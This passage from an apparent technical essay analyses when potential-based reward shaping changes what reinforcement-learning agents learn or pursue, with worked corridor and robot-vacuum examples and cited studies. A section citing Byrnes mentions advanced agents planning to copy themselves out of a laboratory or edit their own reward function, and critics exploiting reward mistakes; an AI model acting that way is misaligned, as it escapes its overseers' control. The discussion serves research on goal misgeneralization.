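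Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and adds the advice to the agent's estimates only when the agent chooses an action, with a weight that fades to zero during training. The agent then learns the task's own action values, and the advice affects only which experiences it learns from.

### When there is more than one solution

In a single-agent task, enough exploration and training will correct any preference that makes the agent's policy worse, but they need not remove a preference between two equally good solutions.

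Suppose each of the two equally good doors in the hall opens onto its own landing, from which a single step reaches the dock and earns 1. Both doors are then worth 0.9. Let the potential be 2 for the left landing and 0 for the hall and the right landing, with a learning rate of 0.5 as before. In the table that starts with these potentials, the left landing's estimate falls from 2 towards 1, while the right landing's rises from 0 towards 1. After one trip through the left door, that door's estimate is 0.9 and never drops lower, while the right door's estimate never reaches 0.9. The gap between the doors' estimates shrinks towards zero, but after that one trip the greedy choice is always the left door, however often the agent explores the right one. With random rewards, the preference could still flip.

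That habit applies to one door, and a table can't extend it to a door the agent has never encountered. But the example shows how shaping can permanently select one optimal policy without changing the set of optimal policies.

The effect can be larger when several agents learn together, because their solutions may not all be equally good. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The single-agent argument still applies because, while the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping lowers an agent's return by the same amount whatever it does, and so does not change which of its policies are best. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014),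 in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria of some game.

Rewarding one agent for another's success is an example of such a change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off cooperating. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

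Devlin and Kudenko also extended Wiewiora's equivalence to several agents, so a potential still acts as a set of starting estimates. These estimates matter more than they do for a single agent because each agent's environment includes others that are still learning, so the usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the optimum does not apply. A change in one agent's exploration also changes what all the others experience.

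They demonstrated this in a two-agent game with the rewards that Grześ later used. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: take the safe branch, match on a, or match on b.

One set of agents had no shaping. A second had a potential that rose along the path to matching, and a third had one that rose along the path to a mismatch. Each experiment lasted 100,000 episodes and was repeated 100 times. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time. The potential favoring a match raised this to 100%, and the one favoring a mismatch lowered it to 0%. Agents in the third set settled on the safe branch instead of learning to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They settled after 10,000 episodes, compared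 with 29,000 for the unshaped agents. A fourth set, rewarded for reaching the same states as the third but not in potential-based form, did learn to mismatch.

The bad potential probably led to early mismatches, which taught the first agent to avoid the risky branch. After that, the agents had few chances to learn that matching was worth 10. The theorem held in every shaped run that met its conditions, but the potential determined whether the agents earned 10 or 9.

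The agents may still have had the same goal, because an agent that takes the safe branch may have learned to expect a mismatch. One could test this by pairing it with a partner that always plays a and letting it learn again. If it soon switched to matching, the difference would have been in its estimates, not its goal. Devlin and Kudenko did not run such a test.

Like shaping, the speed of learning updates can select among equilibria. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players remember the previous round. For some settings, the game has two equilibria, one in which both players always defect and one in which they cooperate until somebody defects. Changing how quickly the agents moved from their old action values to newly learned ones left the equilibria unchanged but altered how often the agents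 reached each one. Slower updating could favour either cooperation or defection, depending on the gaps between action values. Shaping with a potential on states leaves those gaps unchanged, so it could not influence a learner that knew the gaps exactly and acted only on them.

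## Policy-gradient agents, where the exact update ignores the potential

A table-based learner chooses actions using its estimates of Q. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, which is usually a neural network that maps a state to a probability for each action. Engineers use these methods to train walking robots and, in modified form, language models. These methods also provide the strongest argument that potential-based shaping does not change a trained agent's goals.

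### How the update works

The agent first plays some episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm calculates which small change to the network's weights would make that action more likely in that state. It multiplies this change by a score for how well things went afterwards, averages the results and moves the weights a small step in that direction. In symbols, the average is

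g = E[∇ log π(a|s) × score]

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in weights that most quickly raises the logarithm of the action's probability. The logarithm compensates for likely actions being sampled more often. REINFORCE, the earliest method of this kind, scores an action by the return that followed it, as Lehmann (2024) explains in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

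The algorithm can subtract a baseline, which is any number that depends only on the state, from the score without changing the average update. This works because the probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. A good baseline makes the individual updates less noisy. If every action in a state leads to a return of about 100, subtracting 100 leaves only the differences between the returns. The usual baseline is the critic's estimate of V(s), which turns the score into an estimate of the advantage.

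### Why the potential drops out

Potential-based shaping lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s), whatever the policy. V(s) is the average of those action values, so it falls by the same amount, and the advantage stays the same:

A′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s, a)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this holds for any policy. That includes the poor policies an agent has for most of its training.

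The corridor with potentials of 0, 1 and 2 shows the effect. These are the true values for a new agent that goes forward or back with equal probability:

| Square | V, unshaped | V, shaped | Advantage of forward, unshaped | Advantage of forward, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| s1 | 0.524 | −0.476 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| s2 | 0.736 | −1.264 | 0.264 | 0.264 |

Suppose a shaped and an unshaped run start with the same weights, and the algorithm computes each gradient exactly, by averaging over all possible episodes. The first gradients are equal, so the weights are still equal after the first step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two runs have identical policies whenever training stops. This assumes that the potential is fixed and meets the theorem's conditions, and that the policy and the critic are separate networks.

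Policies with identical weights act the same way in every state, so any goal a researcher infers from the agent's behaviour, or finds inside the policy network, is the same with and without shaping. Shaping therefore won't correct a wrong goal, and an agent that would have learned to seek red things instead of doors will still learn to do so. The critics differ by Φ, which matters if the agent uses its critic to plan.

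*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the same identity to language models. It interprets the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives each token (a word or part of a word) as a potential-shaped version of an underlying reward, and shows that the exact policy gradient is the same for both rewards.

This argument also implies that shaping cannot speed up learning when the gradients are exact. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's limitations. Any help shaping gives a policy-gradient agent must therefore come from the approximations in real training, and shaping can change the resulting agent through those same approximations.

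### Noise from a finite sample

Real algorithms estimate the gradient from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the agent at s2 goes forward half the time and a single weight controls that choice, so ∇ log π is 0.5 for forward and −0.5 for back. Without shaping or a baseline, stepping into the goal gives a return of 1 and an update of +0.5, which makes forward more likely. Shaping changes the return for the same step to −1 and the update to −0.5, so forward becomes less likely.

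Steps back correct for this on average. Their mean update is −0.236 without shaping and +0.764 with it, so the overall average is +0.132 in both cases. But if the agent updates its policy after a single successful step, the shaped and unshaped runs move in opposite directions and collect different experience from then on.

Gupta and colleagues use one-step episodes to prove that shaping can make the updates noisier. In these episodes, the score is the reward minus the potential of the starting state. If the reward is 1 and the potential is 3, the score changes from 1 to −2, and the squared size of the update, leaving out the factor ∇ log π, rises from 1 to 4. A potential of 1 would reduce it to zero. In this setting, a positive potential always increases the noise if it is more than twice the reward of every action. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may happen when a designer uses the optimal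 values as the potential while the policy is still poor.

Sampling noise can have lasting effects when a task has several good solutions. An agent that starts out indifferent between two equally good doors stays indifferent if it learns from exact gradients. If it learns from samples, a positive score makes it more likely to use the same door again, and a negative score makes it less likely. The potential of the hall can change the sign of that score, and so affect which door the agent ends up using habitually.

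### A critic that has not yet learned the potential

A perfect critic removes this extra noise, because the shaped return and the shaped critic are both lower by Φ(s), so their difference is unchanged. But a new critic usually starts with estimates near zero, and it would have to start at −Φ to cancel the potential from the beginning.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values for tables has a counterpart here. Write N(s) for the output of the critic network. After one step, the shaped agent's error is

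r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γN(s′) − N(s)

An unshaped agent whose critic is N(s) + Φ(s), where N is the network's output and Φ is fixed, has exactly the same error as the shaped agent. The two agents therefore make the same updates, even when they learn from samples.

How much a wrong critic matters depends on how the algorithm estimates the advantage. Many algorithms use the generalized advantage estimation of Schulman and colleagues. It starts with the critic's one-step error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and adds up the errors that follow:

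Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, all of the critic's estimates cancel except the one for the starting state, which is a harmless baseline, so the result is noisy but right on average even if the critic is inaccurate. At λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the result is much less noisy but biased unless the critic is accurate. Values in between trade noise against bias.

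Schulman and colleagues interpret their method as reward shaping. The one-step error δ is the reward the agent would receive if V were the potential, and the estimate is a sum of these shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. If V is exact, the next shaped reward is enough to judge an action. An agent trained this way already shapes its own reward with a learned potential, and the designer's Φ is added to that potential.

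The steeper discount leaves some of Φ behind. If λ is below 1, the designer's potential contributes

−Φ(x₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(x₁) + γλΦ(x₂) + (γλ)²Φ(x₃) + …]

The first term is a harmless baseline, but the other terms depend on which states the agent's actions lead to. The weights on those other terms add up to about 0.83 when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The critic cancels these terms if it has learned −Φ, but not if it outputs zero.

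In the corridor with λ = 0 and a critic at zero, going forward from s1 scores 0.8 and going back scores −1. This gap of 1.8 is more than six times the true gap of 0.276. Without shaping, both actions would score zero and the agent would learn nothing at s1. The leftover term therefore both speeds up learning and biases it. A potential that decreased towards the goal would push the agent the wrong way until the critic learned to offset it. If training stopped before then, the policy would keep the error.

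As Lehmann notes, the policy and the critic may also share part of a network. When the critic learns −Φ, it changes weights that the policy uses, so the policies can differ even if every gradient is exact.

### Other ways the potential gets in

Many algorithms update the policy after a fixed number of steps, even if the episode is still going. After k steps, the shaped return still contains γᵏΦ(x_k), the end term in Jenner and colleagues' formula. A3C, an actor-critic method that Lehmann describes, adds the critic's estimate of the remaining return. If the critic accurately estimates the shaped return, its estimate includes −Φ(x_k), so the potential cancels. If the critic still outputs zero, the agent gets credit for being in a high-potential state when the update happens. With γ = 0.99 and updates every 24 steps, that potential is weighted at 79%.

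**Reward normalization.** Training code often divides rewards by a running measure of their spread. Large shaping rewards increase the spread and so shrink the task reward. A3C adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, to encourage exploration. If shaping doubles the divisor, the task reward counts half as much while the bonus stays the same, so the policy stays more random than it would without shaping. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately.

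Some code clips every reward to a range such as −1 to 1, which can undo even the 1999 guarantee. If the corridor's potentials are 0, 3 and 6, stepping from s1 to s2 earns 2.4, which is clipped to 1, and stepping back earns −3.3, which is clipped to −1. Each round trip then yields 0.1 after discounting, so shuttling forever from s1 is worth about 0.53. Finishing from s1 is worth only 0.1, because the last step earns −5, clipped to −1, so the best policy is again never to reach the goal.

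Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, uses a different kind of clipping. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than, say, 20% on one batch of data. The clipping limits increases for actions with positive scores and decreases for actions with negative scores. If the critic is untrained, the potential can change the sign of a score and therefore which limit applies.

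A baseline's effect on the update averages to zero only when the actions are drawn from the current policy. Suppose the policy at s2 now goes forward 80% of the time, but the data come from an earlier policy that did so 50% of the time. The average of ∇ log π over those data is −0.3. Without a critic, the shaping adds −Φ(s2) = −2 to every score, which pushes the policy toward going forward by 0.6, whether or not forward is the right direction. Weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one removes the error, but Gupta and colleagues note that many methods leave out most of these ratios because the ratios add noise.

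Stored data cause a further problem when the potential changes during training. A 2012 extension of the theorem allows such changes if each shaping reward uses the potential of s at the time the agent left it and the potential of s′ at the time the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma compares ways of applying this to stored steps. Updating only the potential of s′ breaks the cancellation. Updating both gives a valid shaping reward for a fixed potential, but the rewards the critic learns from then change whenever the potential does. Storing the original rewards keeps the record accurate, but mixes steps from many potentials in one batch. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best.

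### Which guarantees survive

Bahrpeyma separates three questions: whether shaping preserves the right optimum, whether learning is stable, and whether the source of the shaping signal stays reliable as the policy reaches new states. Using a potential-based form resolves only the first. The review finds that the main invariance theorems describe the decision problem and do not establish what happens when a system combines neural networks, learned critics and replayed data. Algorithms that use only fresh data avoid the replay problem, but a changing potential can still distort their critics' estimates.

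In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to an agent trained with PPO and generalized advantage estimation, using a language model's 0 to 1 score of the agent's progress as the potential. They checked the theorem by listing all four policies in a three-state problem, and the best policy stayed the same even when the potential was up to 20 times the task reward.

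They conclude that a poor potential can only slow learning and cannot change the optimum. They are right about the optimum in their three-state problem, but with λ below 1 a poor potential can also bias the updates, so a run that stops early may end with a worse policy than it would have without shaping.

Their algorithm also has a flaw that the three-state check could not reveal. The potential depends on the current subgoal, such as finding a key. When the agent completes a subgoal, the system moves to the next one, but the algorithm still uses the old subgoal for both terms of that step's shaping reward, γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s). On the next step it subtracts the potential of s′ under the new subgoal, which no longer cancels the γΦ(s′) it added before. If the language model gives the completed subgoal a score near 1 and the new one a score near 0, the agent keeps a bonus for completing the old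 subgoal. Using the new subgoal for the γΦ(s′) term would make the terms cancel again.

### A humanoid robot with and without potentials

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two forms of shaping on a simulated robot with ten controllable leg joints. They trained it with PPO to run and turn at commanded speeds. One set of agents received only the baseline rewards, mainly for matching the commands, with penalties for jerky or strained movement. A second set also received direct rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. A third set also received shaping rewards that used the same three quantities as potentials. They trained each set ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots per run.

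All three sets of agents reached similar performance. The agents with potentials learned only slightly faster and scored only slightly higher on the baseline rewards, but their results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping.

The agents without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this helped them avoid falling sideways early in training, but the habit persisted and made fast turns harder. Both kinds of shaping removed it, so adding potentials did change the course of training and the resulting policy here. But a gait is a way of following commands, not a goal, and the researchers did not test what the agents would pursue if the task changed.

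The approximations of real training may not be the only cause, because the shaping reward did not use the agent's own discount factor. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potentials could make learning unstable, so they used 1 in the shaping reward and 0.99 for the agent, and acknowledged that this gives up the guarantee. Their shaping reward was therefore

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

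The bracket is correct potential-based shaping. The last term is a direct reward for good posture, at 1% of the potential.

That term is at least 100 times smaller than the rewards in the direct version, which helps explain the clearest result. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal size, the agents with potentials performed much the same. Agents with large direct rewards maximized those rewards at the expense of running well, especially when the reward was for staying upright, since a running body leans and sways. Even at the normal weights, the directly rewarded robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the rewarded height, while the one with potentials ran at 0.639 metres.

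## Planning agents that carry a shaped reward into a changed world

A table-based learner or a policy network stores what to do in each state, while a planning agent works it out when it has to act. It uses a model of the world to simulate several courses of action, scores each one and carries out the highest-scoring one. The scoring criterion is the closest thing to a goal that anyone could find by inspecting an agent's internals. If the agent learned from a shaped reward, that criterion may include the shaping.

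Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner scores its plans with R + F, the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, or with a critic trained on that sum. Training won't necessarily produce such a robot, but if potential-based shaping can become part of a goal, the effect should be easiest to see in this case. When would this robot behave differently from one that plans with R alone?

### Why the difference may never show

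If the robot adds up rewards over the whole future, with the same discount factor as the shaping, the shaping lowers every plan's score by Φ(x₀), the potential of the room the robot is in now. This leaves the whole ranking of plans unchanged, so even a planner that considers only three plans will pick the same one with or without the shaping.

This does not depend on the layout of the flat, so the owner can move the dock, block a door or build an extension. If the new room has a very high potential, the robot gains that amount on entering and loses it on leaving, and after discounting the two cancel. If the robot stays in the room forever, it loses (1 − γ) times the potential at each step, which adds up to the same loss after discounting. The only requirement is the theorem's usual one, that the potential is bounded and is zero wherever an episode ends.

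Skalse and colleagues catalogued what an observer can learn about a reward from different kinds of evidence. The observer can work out the potential from an agent's action values, but not from the policies computed from them, even if noise sometimes makes the agent take worse actions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for agents that also earn a reward for keeping their actions varied. Watching such agents for longer would not help an observer work out the potential.

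Other reward changes that preserve the optimum can stop doing so when the world changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steers right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of those moves, and another −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for steering right, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the agent goes exactly where it steers, the first reward sends it right and the second sends it left. Potential-based shaping never causes this kind of reversal, provided the agent computes it from the states it actually passes through.

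Conversely, two rewards produce the same preferences between all gambles over possible futures from a given state only if they differ by potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Economists treat utility functions similarly, because adding a constant or changing the scale does not change what someone prefers. On that view, the shaped and unshaped robots have the same goal, and the potential changes only how that goal is represented numerically.

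Some comparisons would still reveal the shaping. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for the bedroom, hall and kitchen, the shaped robot gives a future that starts in the bedroom a score of 0.81 and one that starts in the kitchen a score of −1, while the unshaped robot scores the kitchen higher. But if the robot can choose which room to move to, that move also earns a shaping reward, and the shaped robot chooses the kitchen too. The catalogue also shows that comparisons between fragments of a future can reveal the potential. A planner makes such comparisons when it cannot look all the way ahead.

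### Looking only a few steps ahead

A planner that simulates N steps and ignores everything afterwards gives each plan a score of

task rewards over N steps + γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

The last term is the same for every plan, but the middle term depends on where the plan stops. The potential therefore acts as a built-in rating of each stopping place. It doesn't affect the choice between two plans that end in the same room after the same number of steps.

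If the potential equals the true optimal values, the middle term equals the value of the rest of the future, so the robot plans perfectly while looking only one step ahead. An unshaped robot with the same lookahead would predict zero reward for every move in the bedroom and hall, so it would have no basis for choosing one move over another.

A rougher potential can help or hurt. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, a robot that looks one step ahead still reaches the dock from every room, but one that looks two steps ahead never docks. In the kitchen, docking is worth 1, while going to the hall and back is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. So the robot drives to the hall, makes a new plan, returns to the kitchen and repeats the trip. Looking nine or more steps ahead guarantees docking from any room, because a potential of 2 is then worth at most 0.77 after discounting, less than the 0.81 for docking from the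 bedroom.

The potential can also send the robot to the wrong place after the flat changes. Suppose the perfect potential for the original flat is 0.81 for the bedroom, 0.9 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen. The owner then moves the dock from beyond the kitchen to an alcove beyond the bedroom, and walls off its old spot. The robot has an up-to-date model of the flat but still uses the old potentials. Looking one step ahead from the hall, it scores the kitchen at 0.9 and the bedroom at 0.729, before subtracting the hall's potential. It drives to the kitchen and stays there, pushing against the wall where the dock used to be.

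By the behavioural test, the kitchen is this robot's goal, because the robot goes there competently in a new situation and an unshaped robot with the same lookahead would not. But if the same robot looks three steps ahead from the kitchen, it finds a plan that reaches the new dock. The plan is worth 0.81, against 0.729 for staying, so the robot leaves at once. Its attraction to the kitchen substituted for the steps it could not foresee, and better planning removes that attraction.

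### Relying on the critic alone

An agent might also choose its next state using only the values its critic assigns. Without shaping, the critic assigns the three rooms values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which guide the robot as far as the kitchen. To dock, the robot also needs the task reward, because a critic assigns zero to a state from which no more reward can be earned.

With the perfect potential, an accurate shaped critic assigns every room a value of zero, so a robot guided by the critic alone has no preference between rooms and wanders, even though its training was flawless. If it also had a policy, that policy would drive straight to the dock. All the information about which room is better is in the shaping reward, which this robot does not use.

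With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, the result is worse. The shaped critic's values are 0.81 for the bedroom, −0.1 for the hall and −1 for the kitchen, so the robot retreats from the hall to the bedroom and stays there. An engineer could cause this by accident by removing the shaping reward after training, reasonably treating it as only a training aid, but keeping the critic. In the hall, going forward then scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and going back scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. The robot never docks unless it starts in the kitchen. Adding the potential back to the critic would fix this.

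An agent's critic can also mislead someone trying to infer the agent's goal. Adamczyk and colleagues propose using an agent's solution to an old task to shape the reward for a new one, for instance when the goal in a maze has moved. The old optimal values become the potential, so the new critic learns only the difference between the two tasks. If the tasks were identical, the critic's values would be zero everywhere, and someone who didn't know its history might conclude that the agent was indifferent to everything.

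A critic that rates actions doesn't have this problem, because shaping preserves the ranking of the actions in each room. A critic leads to wrong choices only when the agent uses it to compare different states and leaves out the rewards for moving between them.

### A different discount factor

A planner may weigh the future differently from the way its designer did in training. An engineer might lower the discount factor to make planning faster, for example. If the shaping uses γ and the planner uses γ′, the shaping reward splits into two parts:

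γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

As with the humanoid runners, the bracketed expression is harmless shaping and the remaining term is a direct reward. Here the robot earns that reward every time it enters a state with high potential.

With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, shaping for 0.9 and planning at 0.5, the leftover reward is 0.4 for entering the hall and 0.8 for entering the kitchen. From the kitchen, shuttling between the two forever is worth

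(0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.07

Docking is worth only 1, so the robot never docks. The same happens at any planning discount factor between about 0.16 and 0.64. At factors closer to 0.9, the leftover reward is too small to keep the robot from docking. Below 0.16, the robot discounts future reward so heavily that it takes the task reward at once.

If the planner is more patient, so that γ′ is higher than γ, the leftover term instead penalizes entering high-potential states. Suppose the potentials are 0 in the bedroom, 4 in the hall and 8 in the kitchen, which is harmless at 0.9, and the robot plans at 0.99. The penalty is now 0.36 for entering the hall and 0.72 for entering the kitchen. From the bedroom, the whole trip to the dock is worth about −0.09, while pushing against the bedroom wall is worth 0, so the robot stays in the bedroom.

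Skalse and Abate use a three-state example to show how large this effect can be. An agent in the first state can go to the third directly or through the second. If the second state has potential X, the shaping adds γX when the agent enters it and subtracts X one step later, when the agent leaves. Discounted by the original γ, these terms cancel. Under a different discount factor γ′, the detour gains (γ − γ′)X. Since X can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the discount factor can reverse the agent's choice. They use this to prove that an observer who knows only the behaviour a reward produces at one discount factor has no guarantee about the behaviour it will produce at another.

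That is a worst case over all possible potentials. If the potentials are about as large as the task's own values and the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89, the leftover at each step is about 1% of the potential. The humanoid runners had a leftover of this size, and it did not seem to make them neglect running for posture. But they had the same mismatch in training and could adjust to it, which a planner that carries its reward into a new task has had no chance to do.

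### Different dynamics

Potential-based shaping stays harmless after a door is blocked if the agent looks up the potential of the room it actually enters. But an agent that learned its reward from experience may have stored only that driving forward in the hall earns 0.8, without storing that this was because driving forward used to lead to the kitchen.

Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to from s. A shaped reward stored by state and action then contains the term γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the action starts to lead to a different state, this term no longer matches the state the agent reaches, so the shaping terms no longer cancel when summed.

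This example uses the potentials 0, 1 and 2 again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The owner shuts the door between the hall and the kitchen and moves the dock to an alcove beyond the bedroom. The robot is in the hall and knows about both changes. If it computes the shaping from the rooms it enters, driving to the new dock scores −0.1 and staying in the hall forever scores −1, so it drives to the dock. If it stores the shaping by action, every push against the closed door earns 0.8, and pushing forever is worth 8. The trip to the dock still scores −0.1, so the robot pushes against the door forever.

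Fu and colleagues tested a version of this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries to infer an expert's reward from the expert's behavior. They then changed the environment and trained a new agent on the inferred reward. When the inferred reward can be any function of states and actions, the algorithm tends to learn the expert's advantage, which is the task reward shaped with the expert's value function. In the original environment, the best actions then earn zero and all others earn less, so the reward favors copying the expert.

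The smallest test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where agents earned a reward only for acting in one state. After the transitions changed, agents trained on the action-based reward did only slightly better than random ones. In another test, an agent had to reach a target in a small maze after a wall had moved. The action-based rewards led agents along the expert's old route, which was now blocked.

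To fix this, the researchers made the inferred reward depend only on the current state. Their algorithm also learns a separate shaping term that absorbs the expert's value function, which they then discard. In the random environments this recovered the true reward, and in the maze the agents consistently found their way round the moved wall. In the hardest test, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Agents trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with their back legs. They scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with the other methods did not move forward at all.

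Fu and colleagues also prove that if the true reward depends only on states and the environment's states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward that gives the right behaviour in one environment gives it in all of them. A reward for being at the dock depends only on the state, but a penalty for braking hard depends on an action.

These experiments come closest to directly testing a planner that has internalized a shaping term. An inference algorithm, not a designer, produced the shaping, and the new agents were trained on the reward rather than having already internalized it. But the failure in the maze was the kind of goal misgeneralization a shaped planner would show. The agents learned to follow the old route competently when the task was to reach the target.

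### Plans judged by a learned critic

So far the robot's reward has been exact, except in how it was stored. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that advanced agents would usually judge their plans by something less exact. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes actor-critic agents, in which a learned critic judges plans and the reward function plays no part until the agent has acted. Training pulls the critic towards the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, and an inventive planner seeks out plans unlike anything it has tried. If the plan is to copy itself out of a laboratory or edit its own reward function, correcting the critic after the agent has acted is too late.

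Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person's learned judgement that taking it would be bad controls the decision. Some people go further and take medication that stops alcohol or opioids from being rewarding. Byrnes reasons from the design of planning agents and from human cases, not from experiments on trained agents.

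On this account, the effect of shaping depends on what the critic rates. If the critic rates whole plans that start from the robot's current position, an accurate critic subtracts the same Φ(x₀) from each, and shaping is harmless. If it rates imagined outcomes, such as being in the kitchen, it rates each outcome lower by that outcome's potential, and the robot may avoid the places the designer meant to recommend.

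An inaccurate critic causes trouble either way. Many planners add the critic's rating C of the final state to the rewards along the way, so that each plan scores

task rewards + γᴺ[Φ(x_N) + C(x_N)] − Φ(x₀)

An accurate critic trained on the shaped reward learns V − Φ, so the potential Φ cancels inside the bracket. The critic has not been trained on states the robot has never visited, so the potential may not cancel there.

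Suppose the flat is back to its original layout and the owner adds a storeroom off the hall. The storeroom is a dead end, but the designer's formula gives it a potential of 2. The critic was not trained on it and outputs 0. A robot planning one step ahead from the hall scores the storeroom at 0.9 × (2 + 0) = 1.8 and the kitchen at 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9. These scores omit the potential of the robot's current room, which is subtracted equally from every option. The robot drives into the storeroom and stays there, because staying scores 1.8 and returning to the hall scores 0.81. An unshaped robot whose critic also outputs 0 for the storeroom would go to the kitchen and dock.

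If the critic is still learning, its estimate for the storeroom falls towards the accurate −1.19 and the robot is no longer drawn there. If training has ended, the robot stays in the storeroom. A potential that would be harmless in a fully trained critic can therefore keep attracting the robot if the critic stops learning too soon.

Byrnes does not think more training fully solves the problem. He warns that a critic which fits the reward too closely will also learn to exploit the reward's mistakes, and that stopping its updates early to avoid this makes the result depend on the path training took. Potential-based shaping gives a fully trained critic no new loophole to exploit, but it makes stopping early riskier, because the critic may keep a partly cancelled potential. In a comment on the post, he says that most reinforcement learning algorithms produce reward-maximising agents after unlimited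 time in a finite, fully explored environment, but that otherwise "all bets are off".

A potential Φ that stays close to the true values in new situations could also help the critic, which would only have to learn small corrections, so its errors there would matter less. The robot's value estimates for unfamiliar places would then come mostly from the designer's formula rather than the critic, which is an improvement only if the formula generalises better.

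### Which shaping terms become goals

If someone could read the reward out of a planner, comparing it directly with the task reward would be misleading, because harmless shaping can make the two look very different. Skalse and Abate describe a way to remove the harmless part. Choose any policy, compute its values V under the reward in question, and replace the reward for each move by

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

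averaged over the states the move might lead to. Potential-based shaping disappears because it changes R and V by amounts that cancel. Jenner and colleagues offer an alternative that picks out the smallest reward, by a measure like ordinary length, among all those that differ only by potential-based shaping.

In the corridor, with the policy of always driving forward, turning back in the kitchen scores −0.19 under both the shaped and the unshaped reward. At a planning discount factor of 0.5, it scores −0.75 without shaping and +0.05 with it, and this change of sign is the agent's new preference for shuttling. The comparison therefore has to use the discount factor and the world the agent will plan with, not those it was trained with.

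By this standard, an internalized potential is harmless if the planner computes it from the states it reaches, uses the matching discount factor, and either looks far enough ahead or has an accurate critic to estimate the reward beyond its lookahead. A short lookahead or a half-trained critic can make the robot pursue the wrong room, but only because it is mistaken about how to earn its reward, and it would stop if it planned further or learned more.

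A mismatched discount factor and a shaping reward stored by action are more serious, because they change what earns reward. If a robot receives a reward of 0.8 each time it pushes against a closed door, pushing is correct by its own criterion, and a better planner would only make it push more reliably. In these cases the shaping has become part of the agent's goal, even though it left the optimal policies unchanged in training.

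## Agents given bonuses for exploring

Some added rewards may be worth pursuing for their own sake, unlike the shaping rewards discussed so far. Designers meant those only as hints, so an agent that pursued them for their own sake had gone wrong. Animals seem to value exploration for its own sake. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The chance to explore keeps its appeal without being paired with food, whereas a sound that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal if food stops following it. This suggests that evolution built in the appeal of exploring.

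### When the best reward is not the task reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward a designer should give an agent that has limited time to learn. They separated the agent's reward from its fitness, the designer's measure of success, which serves as the task reward. For a given learning algorithm, they tried thousands of reward functions in a range of environments to find the one that led to the highest average fitness.

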